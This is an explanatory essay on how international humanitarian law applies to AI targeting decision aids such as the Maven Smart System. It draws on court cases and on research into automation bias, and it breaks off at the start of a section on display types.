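# What AI targeting aids must show for human judgments to count in law

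## The decision to attack and the AI systems that feed it

AI targeting aids are computer programs that help armed forces find targets and plan attacks on them. They sort sensor data, such as drone video and intercepted signals, and mark objects that may be worth attacking. Some also propose which target to strike and which weapon to use. A person then approves or rejects the proposal. That decision falls under international humanitarian law (IHL), often called the law of war, which limits what armed forces may attack and how much civilian harm they may cause.

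The main written rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (AP I), a 1977 treaty. Its drafters wrote for military staffs who used maps, radios and aerial photographs, and they placed the central duties on the people "who plan or decide upon an attack".

### Four questions before an attack

An "attack" in AP I is any act of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence, so the rules cover both a defensive artillery salvo and a planned air raid. Whoever plans or decides on an attack must answer four questions.

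*Is the target a military objective?* Article 48 obliges the warring parties to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 52 defines a military objective as an object that contributes effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A bridge may qualify while a supply column depends on it, but no longer qualify once the front has moved. If doubt remains about a house, a school or another object normally used for civilian purposes, the attacker must presume that it is not in military use. Article 50 likewise requires the attacker to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. Article 57 requires planners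 to do everything feasible to verify the target. "Feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. The online casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) includes among those considerations the availability of alternatives and the need to save certain weapons for more important targets later.

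*Can the harm be reduced?* Even when a target is lawful, Article 57 requires the attacker to take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to avoid civilian harm, or at least minimise it. The attacker must also warn civilians in advance unless circumstances do not permit, and must choose the objective that endangers civilians least when several offer a similar military advantage. These duties apply even if the expected harm would not be excessive. A commander who expects two civilian deaths from one plan and none from another, equally practicable plan cannot justify the first by arguing that two deaths would not be excessive.

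The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack expected to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to "the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 51(5)(b) classes such an attack as indiscriminate, and Article 57 forbids launching it. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts. They have no common unit, and the treaty gives no formula for converting one into the other, so a person has to weigh them and needs some estimate of each to do so.

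*Do the facts still hold?* The attacker must cancel or suspend a strike once it is apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the harm would be excessive. IIHL (2021), an address to the Sanremo round table of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law, describes precautions as a continuous obligation that usually lasts until the attack and sometimes through it. The obligation rests on those with the authority and the practical capability to act. Some states have declared that certain precautions concern only commanders above a given level, but the speaker found no reason for that limit in the treaty's text. An officer with the authority to abort a strike lacks the practical capability if their screen stops updating after the approval.

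The United States, Israel and Iran, the three states at war in 2026, have not ratified AP I. They must still follow customary international law, the rules that bind states through general practice accepted as law. James Schoettler explains that a party outside the treaty may have to look there for the rules that apply to it. The standard catalogue is Henckaerts's *List of Customary Rules of International Humanitarian Law*, drawn from an ICRC study. All four questions reappear in it.

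| Question | AP I | Customary rules |
|---|---|---|
| Is the target a military objective? | Articles 48, 52, 57(2)(a)(i) | 1, 7, 8, 16 |
| Can the harm be reduced? | Articles 57(2)(a)(ii), 57(2)(c), 57(3) | 15, 17, 20, 21 |
| Would the harm be excessive? | Articles 51(5)(b), 57(2)(a)(iii) | 14, 18 |
| Do the facts still hold? | Article 57(2)(b) | 19 |

Henckaerts lists these rules as binding in civil wars as well as wars between states, though Rule 21, on choosing the least dangerous of several objectives, only "arguably" applies in civil wars. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2005), in *Precautions in Attack (Rules 15–21)*, trace the duty of precaution to a 1907 Hague convention on naval bombardment and note that no state has made a reservation to Article 57(1), which requires constant care to spare civilians. Proportionality met more resistance. France voted against Article 51 at the drafting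 conference because it thought the paragraph too complex for a state defending itself against invasion, but it entered no reservation to the provision when it ratified (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2005, *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*).

Customary law differs from AP I in two ways that matter for targeting software. Rule 18 explicitly requires parties to do everything feasible to assess whether an attack would cause excessive harm, while AP I only implies this duty in its ban on launching such attacks. Most of the customary precautions also bind "each party to the conflict", where the treaty's wording covers those who plan or decide on an attack. This makes it harder for a state to blame a poorly informed approval on one officer alone, since the state chose what the officer would see.

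The American position has moved towards the treaty. An earlier edition of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual denied that customary law contains any presumption of civilian status. Just Security, a legal forum, called that reading inconsistent with custom. The Department of Defense's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual* announced a revision in 2023 that accepts a legal duty to presume persons and objects protected "unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives", and a duty to take feasible precautions to verify. If an officer's "available information" is mainly a label that software attached to a building, that label alone could be enough to displace the presumption.

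### Aids that display, aids that recommend, and weapons that choose

Militaries have used computers in targeting for decades. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a program that works out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Such a program follows a fixed formula and always returns the same answer to the same input, and an officer can check it by hand. Newer aids extract statistical patterns from large amounts of data, and it is often hard for anyone to retrace how an input led to an output.

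All of these are decision aids, meaning software that gathers, analyses or recommends while a human keeps the decision. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, sorts their functions into describing (filtering and flagging information), predicting (forecasting enemy movements, for example) and prescribing (nominating a target or an optimal course of action). A single product may do all three. An aid that proposes a particular target or attack is a recommender, and it changes the officer's task from forming a view, as when reading radar tracks on a map, to looking for a reason to refuse the proposal.

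Displaying targets is closer to recommending them than it looks, because every display leaves things out. Blanchard and Bruun point out that an aid that sorts targets by priority influences which potential targets the user sees at all. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support" because it implies that the software strengthens the human's role. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue that aids now take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and may constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. They base this on a case study of Israel's reported use of such systems since October 2023, including Lavender, which reportedly marked individual people as suspected militants.

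Autonomous weapons are a separate category because, once someone activates them, they identify, select and strike targets with no further human intervention. Their false identifications can therefore kill directly, whereas those of a decision aid do harm only if a person believes them and acts on them. Some systems can belong to either category, depending on a setting. In the American Patriot missile system's manual mode, the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, while in "auto-fire" mode the system engages it alone. Blanchard and Bruun warn that a decision aid can also become an autonomous weapon in practice, without any change of setting, when operators under time pressure approve whatever it presents.

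### What the Maven Smart System does

The best documented current aid is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. It is the main software platform to come out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to run image recognition on drone video. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's history of the project, recounts that special operators in Somalia found the first version useless and disconnected it, and that even after they began to get some use from it, more than half of its detections were wrong. By 2022 an American army corps was using Maven to pass Ukraine the locations of possible Russian targets, 267 of them on the busiest day.

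The Maven Smart System displays intelligence and recommends actions on the same screen. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, it brings drone video, radar, signals intelligence and documents together on one map. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it from 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition models search the video and put a yellow box around each potential target. Another algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or launchers that could strike it. Large language models, which answer questions in ordinary language, help analysts interpret the enemy's intentions and draft courses of action; Anthropic's Claude has filled that role. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, adds that commanders can have the combined system generate target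 lists by type, rank them by strategic importance and, after a strike, produce new lists from the damage reports within minutes.

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven performed as well as a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that drew on more than 2,000 people. Maven had over 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it now has about 80,000, by extrapolating from Palantir's statement that the number doubles every six months.

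### One recommendation, from sensor to approval

Doctrines divide targeting differently. Blanchard and Bruun condense several of them into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and the means to attack them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. In practice the phases overlap and loop back. A simplified example shows each person's place in the process. Suppose a drone films a walled yard with five lorries in it.

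The image model draws boxes around the lorries and labels them as military vehicles. An *analyst* sees the video with the boxes and labels, can call up other sensor data for the same spot, and confirms or corrects the labels. This settles what the objects look like, but whether they are military objectives may depend on what they carry and for whom, which the video may not show.

A *targeting officer* receives the confirmed detection as a point on the map. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the software lets the officer compare strike options by time to strike, distance and fuel. CSIS reports that the interface also includes information on nearby civilian populations, but none of the three comparison criteria it lists measures danger to civilians. The officer turns the point into a proposal that states the target, the reason for striking it, the weapon and the expected civilian harm.

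A *legal adviser*, whom AP I requires states to make available to commanders, tests the proposal against the four questions. The adviser works mainly from what the officer wrote down and can only give advice. The *commander* has the widest responsibility but usually reads the shortest document. It summarizes how an officer interpreted an analyst's confirmation of a label. If the commander approves the proposal, the judgment that the yard is a lawful target and that the harm is acceptable rests on that summary.

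Commanders relied on summaries long before Maven, and the law does not forbid it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that the earlier process was spread over eight or nine systems and that people moved detections between them by hand. Those transfers were slow, but they gave other people a chance to handle the evidence and notice a problem. Maven removes some of those chances by putting the steps from detection to strike order on a single screen.

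In the platform's favour, Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, has said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. If software collects the data, analysts could spend far longer on each target, or their commanders could have them process far more targets.

### The pace in Iran

The Iran war suggests that much of the gain went into striking more targets. American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what CSIS says was possible before it existed. Breaking Defense reported Stanley's total of "13,000 targets in 38 days", or about 340 a day. According to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, the rate after the tenth day was 300 to 500 a day, and additions to the target list had probably slowed once the original list ran out, because staff must identify and validate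 each new target and develop it into an attack package.

The public record establishes the pace of the campaign but not the quality of the target reviews. The average of 86 seconds per target, from dividing 24 hours by 1,000 targets, is a poor measure of review time because many teams work in parallel, and the existence of an original list means that planners had prepared at least part of the opening strikes beforehand. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the time operators have to review target packages is "exceedingly small", but gave no measurement. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of analytical rigour, but supports this with figures on output and none on error. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor (2026) how the system had performed. As of late November 2026,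 the Pentagon had not released its findings on the gravest known error of the campaign, the first-day strike on a girls' school in Minab.

The one inside account of a review comes from an officer, quoted in Manson's book and by Kraus, who described agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." That might be rubber-stamping, meaning approval without any judgment that could have changed the outcome. It might equally be an expert confirming easy cases at a glance, as a radiologist does with clear scans. We cannot tell which from the quote alone, nor could we from a log of the clicks.

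Article 57 does not contain the word "human", and it can be read as prescribing an analysis that a machine might some day complete as well as a person. Militaries that field decision aids instead argue that a person reviews each target and decides. If that person does not verify or weigh anything, nobody has done the analysis, whatever the software displayed. Whether the person could have done it depends on what the screen showed about the system's confidence level, the sources of its information, the number of civilians the strike might kill, and the alternatives available. This raises the question of when a human approval counts as the judgment the law requires.

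## What courts expect a commander to know

Courts seldom review attacks. When they do, most ask whether a reasonable commander could have made the same decision on the information available at the time. Judges, prosecutors and governments developed this test over some seventy-five years, and AP I does not contain it. None of the leading cases involved software that proposed a target, but they are still the best guide to what a targeting aid must display, because each depended on a particular fact that a commander had, lacked or failed to look for.

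A court's expectations depend on what it is deciding. A criminal court decides whether to punish a person, who gets the benefit of the doubt, while a civil court decides whether a state owes compensation. The state may lose a civil case simply because it cannot explain what its officers did, so a strike can be unlawful even if it is not a crime.

### Honest mistakes and reasonable mistakes

In the autumn of 1944, General Lothar Rendulic was withdrawing a German army through Finnmark, the northernmost province of Norway. He expected Soviet forces to follow in strength and use any shelter he left, so he ordered his troops to remove the inhabitants and burn their houses. The pursuit he expected never came. In 1948, an American military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of this charge in the Hostages case, though it sentenced him to 20 years for other crimes. The judges accepted that, in hindsight,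 one could well conclude that the destruction had served no military need, but they found that the conditions as they appeared to him were enough for an honest belief that it was necessary.

*Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) cites this ruling as the source of the idea that the law assesses a commander's decision by reasonable expectations and not by results. The tribunal itself wrote of honest judgment, which is an easier test to pass. A mistake is honest if the commander sincerely made it, and reasonable if a competent officer could have made it on the same information. An officer who glances at the label "military vehicle", believes it and orders a strike on what turns out to be a school bus has made an honest mistake, but perhaps not a reasonable one. If honesty were enough, commanders could reduce their legal risk by reading less of the information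 available to them.

Under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, an honest mistake of fact excludes guilt if it means that the accused lacked the intent or knowledge the crime requires. The provision does not expressly require the mistake to be reasonable. The duties in Article 57 are stricter, since an officer who did not do everything feasible to verify a target has breached them even if the officer's belief about the target was sincere.

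In 2003, trial judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) convicted Stanislav Galić over a campaign of sniping and shelling against civilians in Sarajevo. From 1992 to 1994 he had commanded the Bosnian Serb corps that besieged the city. To decide whether an attack was proportionate, the judges asked what "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator" could have expected, if that person made reasonable use of the information available. This test excludes hindsight because it considers the perpetrator's circumstances, but it still requires a commander to be reasonably well informed and to make reasonable use of the information.

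In one incident in the judgment, on 1 June 1993, two shells hit a crowd of about 200 people, including soldiers and many children, who were watching a football match in the suburb of Dobrinja. The majority of the judges found the attack unlawful whether or not the gunners knew about the match. If they did not know, they had fired into a residential area without making feasible efforts to verify what they would hit. If they did know and were aiming at the soldiers, the harm to such a crowd would clearly have been excessive.

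An officer whose map shows no civilians in a built-up area is in a similar position, because an empty map may only mean that nobody looked. The comparison is limited because Galić stood trial for a deliberate campaign of terror, so the judges did not have to decide how to treat a careful officer with poor information.

### The duty to go and find out

The clearest statement that commanders must look for information comes from a committee report that no judge ever tested. The ICTY's prosecutor appointed the committee in May 1999, while NATO was bombing Yugoslavia, to assess allegations against the alliance, and the ICTY published the report in 2000. According to the report, a commander "must set up an effective intelligence gathering system" to collect and evaluate information on potential targets, and must direct the forces to use available technical means to identify targets properly. *Applying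 Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) quotes this passage as a summary of the duty to verify.

The committee described this duty as high but not absolute. It left commanders and aircrews some discretion over which resources to use, and it reasoned that a few failures do not necessarily make precautions inadequate if they work in a very high percentage of cases. This reasoning helps a military that fields a targeting aid with a low error rate, but only if someone has measured that rate.

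The committee applied these principles to the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, which killed three people. The planners had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms procurement agency nearby. American intelligence staff had tried to locate the agency from its street address, using a method unsuited to the purpose. The databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996. American officials had visited the new building several times, but nobody had entered its location in the databases. The committee found it inappropriate to assign responsibility to the aircrew or to senior leaders who had received wrong information from another agency.

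The embassy case is the closest of these to the problem of an organisation holding a fact that its decision-makers never see. The committee's answer favoured the individual officers, but it was considering only whether to recommend a criminal investigation. It recommended none, and according to Amnesty International (2000) the prosecutor, Carla Del Ponte, accepted this advice. The United States nevertheless paid China 28 million dollars for the building and 4.5 million for the victims.

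Wolf uses the embassy to show that the duty to verify has two parts. Staff must establish that an object is a lawful target and that it is the object they are about to hit. He imagines planners who gather ample evidence that a factory is a military objective, then order pilots to attack from so high that the pilots cannot tell it from similar civilian factories. The evidence about the factory is wasted if the pilots cannot identify it. A targeting officer therefore needs to see why the object qualifies as a target and how anyone knows that these coordinates belong to it.

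Israel's Supreme Court addressed the duty by reviewing a policy instead of a single strike. Two human rights organisations had challenged the state's practice of killing suspected militants in the West Bank and Gaza. By their count, such strikes had killed close to 300 members of armed organisations and about 150 civilians near them by the end of 2005. In *Public Committee Against Torture v. Government* (2006), Barak, Rivlin and Beinisch held that customary law neither always prohibits nor always permits these killings. The military must examine each case beforehand, an independent investigation must follow, and the court may scrutinise the findings.

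The judgment requires the army to have thoroughly verified information on both a civilian's identity and activities before attacking that person for taking part in hostilities, and the burden on the army is heavy. The army may not attack if it could use a less harmful means, such as arrest. When reviewing a decision, the court would ask whether a reasonable military commander could have made it. A system that reports only how closely someone's phone use resembles that of known militants does not establish who is holding the phone or what that person has done. The judges had in mind individual suspects in territory where Israeli troops could sometimes make arrests. Arrest, at least, would rarely be possible in an artillery battle.

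### Kunduz and Chora

Two night strikes by NATO forces in Afghanistan led to rulings on what a particular officer knew. The courts reached opposite results.

On the evening of 3 September 2009, Taliban fighters hijacked two fuel tankers near Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, and got them stuck on a sandbank in a river. Colonel Georg Klein, who commanded the German base a few kilometres away, feared that the fighters would use the tankers as bombs against it. His two sources of information were infrared video from American aircraft, in which people appeared as dots, and an Afghan informant, who reported by telephone that everyone at the tankers was an insurgent. Klein had his staff check back with the informant at least seven times. The pilots proposed flying low to scatter the people, but Klein declined. Shortly before two in the morning, the aircraft dropped two bombs on his order, killing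 scores of people, many of them villagers who had come to collect free fuel.

Relatives of the dead sued Germany. The Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, dismissed their claims in 2016, mainly because it held that German law on the liability of officials does not cover combat operations abroad. It added that Klein had not breached his duties in any case, because he had used every means of reconnaissance available to him and, on that basis, could not have foreseen that civilians were present.

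Abdul Hanan, who had lost two sons, had meanwhile complained to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), its Grand Chamber found that Germany had investigated the deaths adequately. It did not rule on whether the strike was lawful. The German investigators had been able to reconstruct much of what Klein saw and heard because the infrared video and radio recordings had survived.

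The finding that Klein had exhausted his means is open to question. Seven calls to one informant can show that he is consistent, but he is still only one source. The video fit the informant's report but could not confirm it, because villagers and fighters look the same in infrared at that distance. A targeting aid that displays two such items side by side, both ticked, may suggest that one corroborates the other when it does not. Klein also refused a low pass, which might have reduced the harm.

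The Chora case arose from a much larger battle. On 16 June 2007 Taliban fighters attacked the Chora valley in southern Afghanistan and drove the NATO troops there, mainly Dutch, back to about four square kilometres. At eight in the evening the Dutch commander decided to hold the valley. He requested air strikes on Taliban positions that his forces had identified earlier, including some that nobody could observe any longer. Between 03:10 and 03:43 the next morning, F-16s bombed a walled housing compound, or quala, that his staff had numbered 4131. Airwars' *The Bombing of Quala 4131* (2024) reports at least 11 deaths. Just Security's *Dutch Court, Applying IHL, Delivers Civil Judgment for Victims of 2007 Afghanistan Attack* (2023) reports 18, from four families.

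Survivors and relatives sued the Netherlands, and the district court of The Hague ruled for them (Rechtbank Den Haag, 2022). The court applied the reasonable commander test, excluded hindsight and acknowledged the extreme pressure of the battle. It then reviewed what the Dutch forces had observed.

| Time on 16 June | Observation | Before the bombing | Did the court count it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:58 | Duty officers mark enemy units near the compound on a map | about 20 hours | Yes |
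| Around noon | A platoon comes under fire from roughly the compound's direction | about 15 hours | Yes |
| Just before 17:00 | The platoon comes under mortar fire from 800 metres west of the compound | about 10 hours | No |
| Around 17:30 | An aircraft fires on suspected fighters in a riverbed 400 metres to the east | about 10 hours | No |

The court gave no weight to the two most recent events because it saw no concrete link between them and this compound. It found the two earlier ones relevant but insufficient. Fire from the vicinity did not prove fire from the compound, particularly as the Taliban were moving past it, and the observations were by then too old. The English translation that Bamnios reproduces for the ICRC's casebook in *The Netherlands, Fighting in the Chora District (Afghanistan)* describes the earlier events as "too recent" to justify the bombing, but the Dutch text means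 that they were not recent enough.

The state conceded that these observations could not justify the attack without newer information. It argued that newer intelligence must have existed, perhaps about Taliban commanders inside the compound, but that not everything had been recorded. Airwars reports that A.P. van Wijk, who directed the air support, told the court that new information arrived late that night and that he would never have ordered the strike solely on information more than 12 hours old. The logbooks contained nothing to confirm this.

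The report of the air controller, the soldier who cleared the aircraft to attack, did survive. It described an "enemy firing position" in the compound and gave the source as "own troops in front". This entry harmed the state's case because it pointed to what the ground troops had seen in the morning, not to any late intelligence.

The same controller had given a "positive identification" before the bombs fell. The court explained that this meant the compound in the pilot's sights was the one on the list. Nobody had checked again whether it belonged on the list. The controller's careful confirmation just before the attack was therefore not the verification the law required. A single on-screen button labelled "confirm target" could refer to either check, which makes the two easy to confuse.

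Rechtbank Den Haag held that a state which deliberately bombs a home must be able to explain which circumstances justified treating it as a military objective, and that the Netherlands had not done so. It did not find that the compound was civilian or that anyone had committed a war crime. The ruling is final. In the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2023), a letter to parliament dated 3 February, the defence minister announced that the state would not appeal because it had no further information to offer. She also wanted soldiers to have better support in recording their decisions on future missions.

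Marten Zwanenburg, a professor of military law, comments in the Lieber Institute's *Dutch Judgment on IHL Compliance in Chora District, Afghanistan* (2022) that the ruling places a heavy burden on the state. The judges did not specify what soldiers can reasonably be expected to record during a battle. His objection is fair for a platoon reporting by radio under mortar fire, as happened at noon that day. It is weaker for an attack prepared on a computer, which can store what it displayed without anyone stopping to write.

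Germany won even though Klein was wrong about who was at the tankers, while the Netherlands lost even though the Dutch may have been right about the compound. The quality of the inquiry explains part of this. Klein had live images and kept asking whether civilians were present, while the Dutch state could not show that anyone had asked about the compound since noon. The legal questions also differed. The Taliban held the tankers and the dispute concerned the people around them, whereas in Chora the status of the building itself was in doubt. The German court also had a separate ground for dismissing the claims, and the Dutch ruling rested on the state's failure to rebut what the plaintiffs said. The two cases do not establish that one informant is enough, or that 15 hours is always too long. How quickly information goes out of date depends on the target, since a firing position may move within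 an hour but a bridge stays where it is.

### When is information "available"?

In these cases, courts judge a decision on the information available when the commander made it, so an error does not become a violation just because the facts later come out. Commanders must also try to get the information they feasibly can, because otherwise they could stay within the law by not asking.

States word the first rule slightly differently. When the United Kingdom ratified AP I, it declared that commanders have to decide based on their assessment of the information "from all sources which is reasonably available to them". Canada's declaration also refers to reasonably available information, and adds that nobody may judge a decision by what came to light later. Austria declared that the information "actually available" at the time is decisive. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) summarises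 the test as a good-faith assessment based on the information "known" to the commander.

These formulas lead to much the same result for an officer working from a paper file, but they diverge for one using a platform like Maven, which pools data from many sources. The data on such a platform could count as reasonably available from "all sources", yet the person who approves a strike knows almost none of it.

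Suppose that, in the earlier example of the walled yard with five lorries, the system also holds a two-day-old message in which an aid agency reports that it is storing flour there. The summary on the commander's screen does not mention the message, and the commander approves the strike. The question is whether the message was available to the commander.

There are good reasons not to count a stored record as available to a commander who didn't know it existed. Rechtbank Den Haag counted only information that the commander had at his disposal, and nobody can use a message without knowing that it exists. After a disaster, any large database will also contain some record that pointed to the truth, and investigators can find it in a minute because they already know what happened. Treating everything in storage as available would therefore mean judging the commander with hindsight. The Belgrade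 committee also declined to blame leaders for a fact that other officials knew and had not passed on.

The opposite answer also has support in the same cases. "Available" is a wider word than "known", and the Galić judges measured the accused against someone reasonably well informed. The Belgrade committee required a system that collects and evaluates information on targets, which would achieve little if the results never reached those who decide. In the Chora case, the court counted the duty officers' map and a radio message to a company command post in the state's favour, without examining whether the task force commander had seen either. If reports from anywhere in a task force can help to justify an attack, they should also be able to count against one. Otherwise a state could protect its commanders by giving them a screen that leaves out unfavourable facts.

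The disagreement largely disappears once the commander's responsibility is separated from the state's. The commander in the example is hardly guilty of a crime for overlooking a message that the software did not display, unless there was some reason to look further, such as a warning that the list of aid sites had not loaded. The state's responsibility depends on whether its forces could feasibly have shown the commander the message. Retrieving it might have taken days if it was in another ministry's archive with no connection to the targeting platform, but only one click if it was attached to the same point on the map. If the model had used the message to lower its score for the yard from 95 to 87, the software had already retrieved it, and the state could hardly argue that showing it was impracticable. None of the courts discussed here has faced such a case, but Article 57's "everything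 feasible" standard points to this result.

A state cannot solve the problem by displaying everything. Trabucco and Larsen warn that the volume of recommendations and data could overwhelm analysts and commanders, especially when targets appear at short notice. A contrary report on page 40 of a file is not usefully available to someone with two minutes to decide. A test based on whether a competent person could have found and understood the fact in the time they had would be more consistent with the Galić formula, which refers to *reasonable use*.

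Better software will probably raise the standard, because the standard depends on what is "feasible". Trabucco and Larsen expect demands for certainty in targeting to grow as systems become more accurate. In 2007 a Dutch staff officer who wanted to know whether anyone had seen fighters in compound 4131 since noon would have had to call around by radio or search the logs by hand. Software that can list every sighting within 100 metres in a few seconds makes that check feasible, and a commander who skips it will find it harder to argue that the omission was reasonable.

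### Can a commander rely on a score that nobody can explain?

Now suppose the screen shows the yard with a score of 87 out of 100 for "military" and no reasons. Wolf recounts press reports that Israel's Lavender system scored people in a similar way. It reportedly rated most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 and proposed those above a threshold as targets, and an operator then checked only that the person was male. Wolf uses these reports as an illustration and cautions that their factual basis is disputed.

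Commanders have always relied on sources whose workings they could not inspect. Klein could not see how his informant reasoned, and few officers could explain how radar distinguishes an aircraft from a flock of birds. Trabucco and Larsen acknowledge the argument that a decision aid merely supplies information, much as human analysts do. If tests in similar terrain and against similar targets had shown that a score of 87 was right more often than the analysts on duty, an officer who ignored it might be acting unreasonably. The lack of an explanation therefore does not by itself make reliance unreasonable.

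But Klein's staff could ask their informant how many people were there and whether any were villagers, while an officer with only a score has no way to ask such questions. Trabucco and Larsen point out that users of an opaque system cannot understand how it reached a recommendation or confirm that it worked as intended. The second problem is more serious for a commander in the field, because a system with an excellent test record may be working today from a broken data feed, and the score will look the same.

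An officer who knows only that the score is 87 also cannot say what the lorries contribute to military action or what advantage their destruction would bring, and Article 52 requires both. If a court later asked why the yard was a target, the officer could answer only that the system had rated it highly. The Netherlands argued similarly when it submitted that there must have been intelligence on the compound. Mark Lattimer of the Ceasefire Centre for Civilian Rights, whom Airwars quotes, paraphrased this as the claim that "the fact it was attacked showed that it was a military target". The Hague court wanted the underlying circumstances, and a score is only a conclusion about them.

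An operator cannot assume that other people have already dealt properly with the circumstances. Wolf describes several decisions made before an operator sees a proposed target: which class of people or objects is lawful to attack, how to sort individuals into that class, and which features to sort them by. He argues that the duty to verify applies to each decision, so much of the protection for civilians can, and sometimes must, come from someone other than the operator. This is a good argument for careful design, but the operator still needs to know which class and features were used. If the class was "members of the armed group" and one feature was frequent contact with known members, a relative or a pharmacist might have the same pattern of calls.

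Trabucco and Larsen recommend giving Danish commanders enough information about a system's training, testing and risks to meet the standard. They say a commander who reasonably doubts the system's reliability must stop using it, even if higher command has ordered its use. They also argue that an Israeli commander could not escape responsibility for civilian deaths by pointing to a recommendation from Gospel, a system that proposes buildings and other fixed targets, because officers at several levels authorise each target.

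Based on existing cases, a commander may reasonably use an unexplained score to decide where to look, and may weigh it with other evidence if its record under similar conditions is known. A score alone should not be enough to treat a home, or a person of uncertain status, as a lawful target, because the rule is to presume civilian status when in doubt. A state that defended such a strike in a court like The Hague's would probably lose. A criminal court might well acquit the commander for honestly believing that the target was lawful.

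### The facts each legal question requires

The table matches each of the four questions from Article 57 with the facts a person needs to answer it. The first question has two rows because the planners in Belgrade had a lawful target but the wrong building, while in Chora the air controller confirmed the right building but no one rechecked that it was a lawful target.

| Legal question | What the person deciding needs to know | Where the need became clear |
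|---|---|---|
| Is this kind of object or person a lawful target? | What it is being used for, or what the person has done; who observed this, from where and when; which observations point the other way; what advantage its destruction would bring now | Chora; Israel's targeted killings judgment |
| Is this the object or person that staff approved? | How staff established the location or identity; what similar objects or people are nearby; when someone last checked the reference data | Chinese embassy in Belgrade |
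| Can the harm be reduced? | Which other weapons, times and methods are practicable, including warning, waiting and arrest; what each would cost in risk or delay | Kunduz; Israel's targeted killings judgment |
| Would the harm be excessive? | Who is likely to be there, in what numbers, and how anyone knows; whether the sources can tell civilians from fighters; the concrete advantage expected from this attack | Galić; Kunduz |
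| Do the facts still hold? | The time since the last observation of the target itself; how quickly a target of this type changes; what has come in since approval; who can still stop the attack | Chora |

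## Why people approve recommendations they should question

An officer can have every fact in that table on the screen and still approve a bad recommendation without using any of them. Psychologists have studied this failure for decades, at first mostly among pilots. They call it automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, either by acting on a wrong recommendation or by missing what the machine did not flag. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) quotes an older definition that describes the output as a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that people accept the machine's answer and stop looking for more information.

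### How a recommendation cuts the search short

In the earlier example of the walled yard with five lorries, an analyst who watches unlabelled video has to work out what the lorries are from their markings, their loads and the people around them. If the software has already labelled each one "military vehicle", the analyst starts with an answer and checks whether anything contradicts it. A canvas cover and a driver in a dark jacket seem to fit, so the analyst moves on without considering that both would fit a flour delivery equally well.

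The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, which comments on a report by the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, warns that people are especially prone to rely on an output that fits what they already expect. For example, staff will be less likely to question the label "military vehicle" in a district they regard as hostile.

The lack of a mark on the map can also mislead people. Staff who are used to seeing schools and clinics marked come to assume that an unmarked building is neither, even if nobody has checked.

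Researchers distinguish *errors of commission*, in which someone acts on a wrong recommendation, from *errors of omission*, in which someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In targeting, a typical error of commission is striking the lorries because they were wrongly labelled, which is a failure to verify the target. A typical error of omission is never asking about the families living behind the yard because no symbol marks them, which undermines the duty to minimise civilian harm.

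Omission errors, in which people miss something because an automated aid didn't flag it, can be very common. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students flew a simple flight simulator, some with an aid that prompted them when something needed attention. When the aid failed to prompt, the students who had it responded to about 59 percent of the events, compared with about 97 percent for students who had the same instruments but no aid.

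The opposite fault, known as algorithm aversion, is to reject good advice. Both faults have killed people. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 in which American Patriot batteries killed three people on their own side, partly because the system misidentified aircraft and partly because established practice favoured its automated settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner carrying 290 people in 1988. In its account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the system's output. General scepticism towards software is therefore not a remedy, and an officer who dismisses a correct warning about civilians has also failed to take a feasible precaution.

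### Displays of status and displays of recommended action

The oldest experiments on this problem compared status displays, which show the user the situation, with command or recommendation displays, which show what to do about it.

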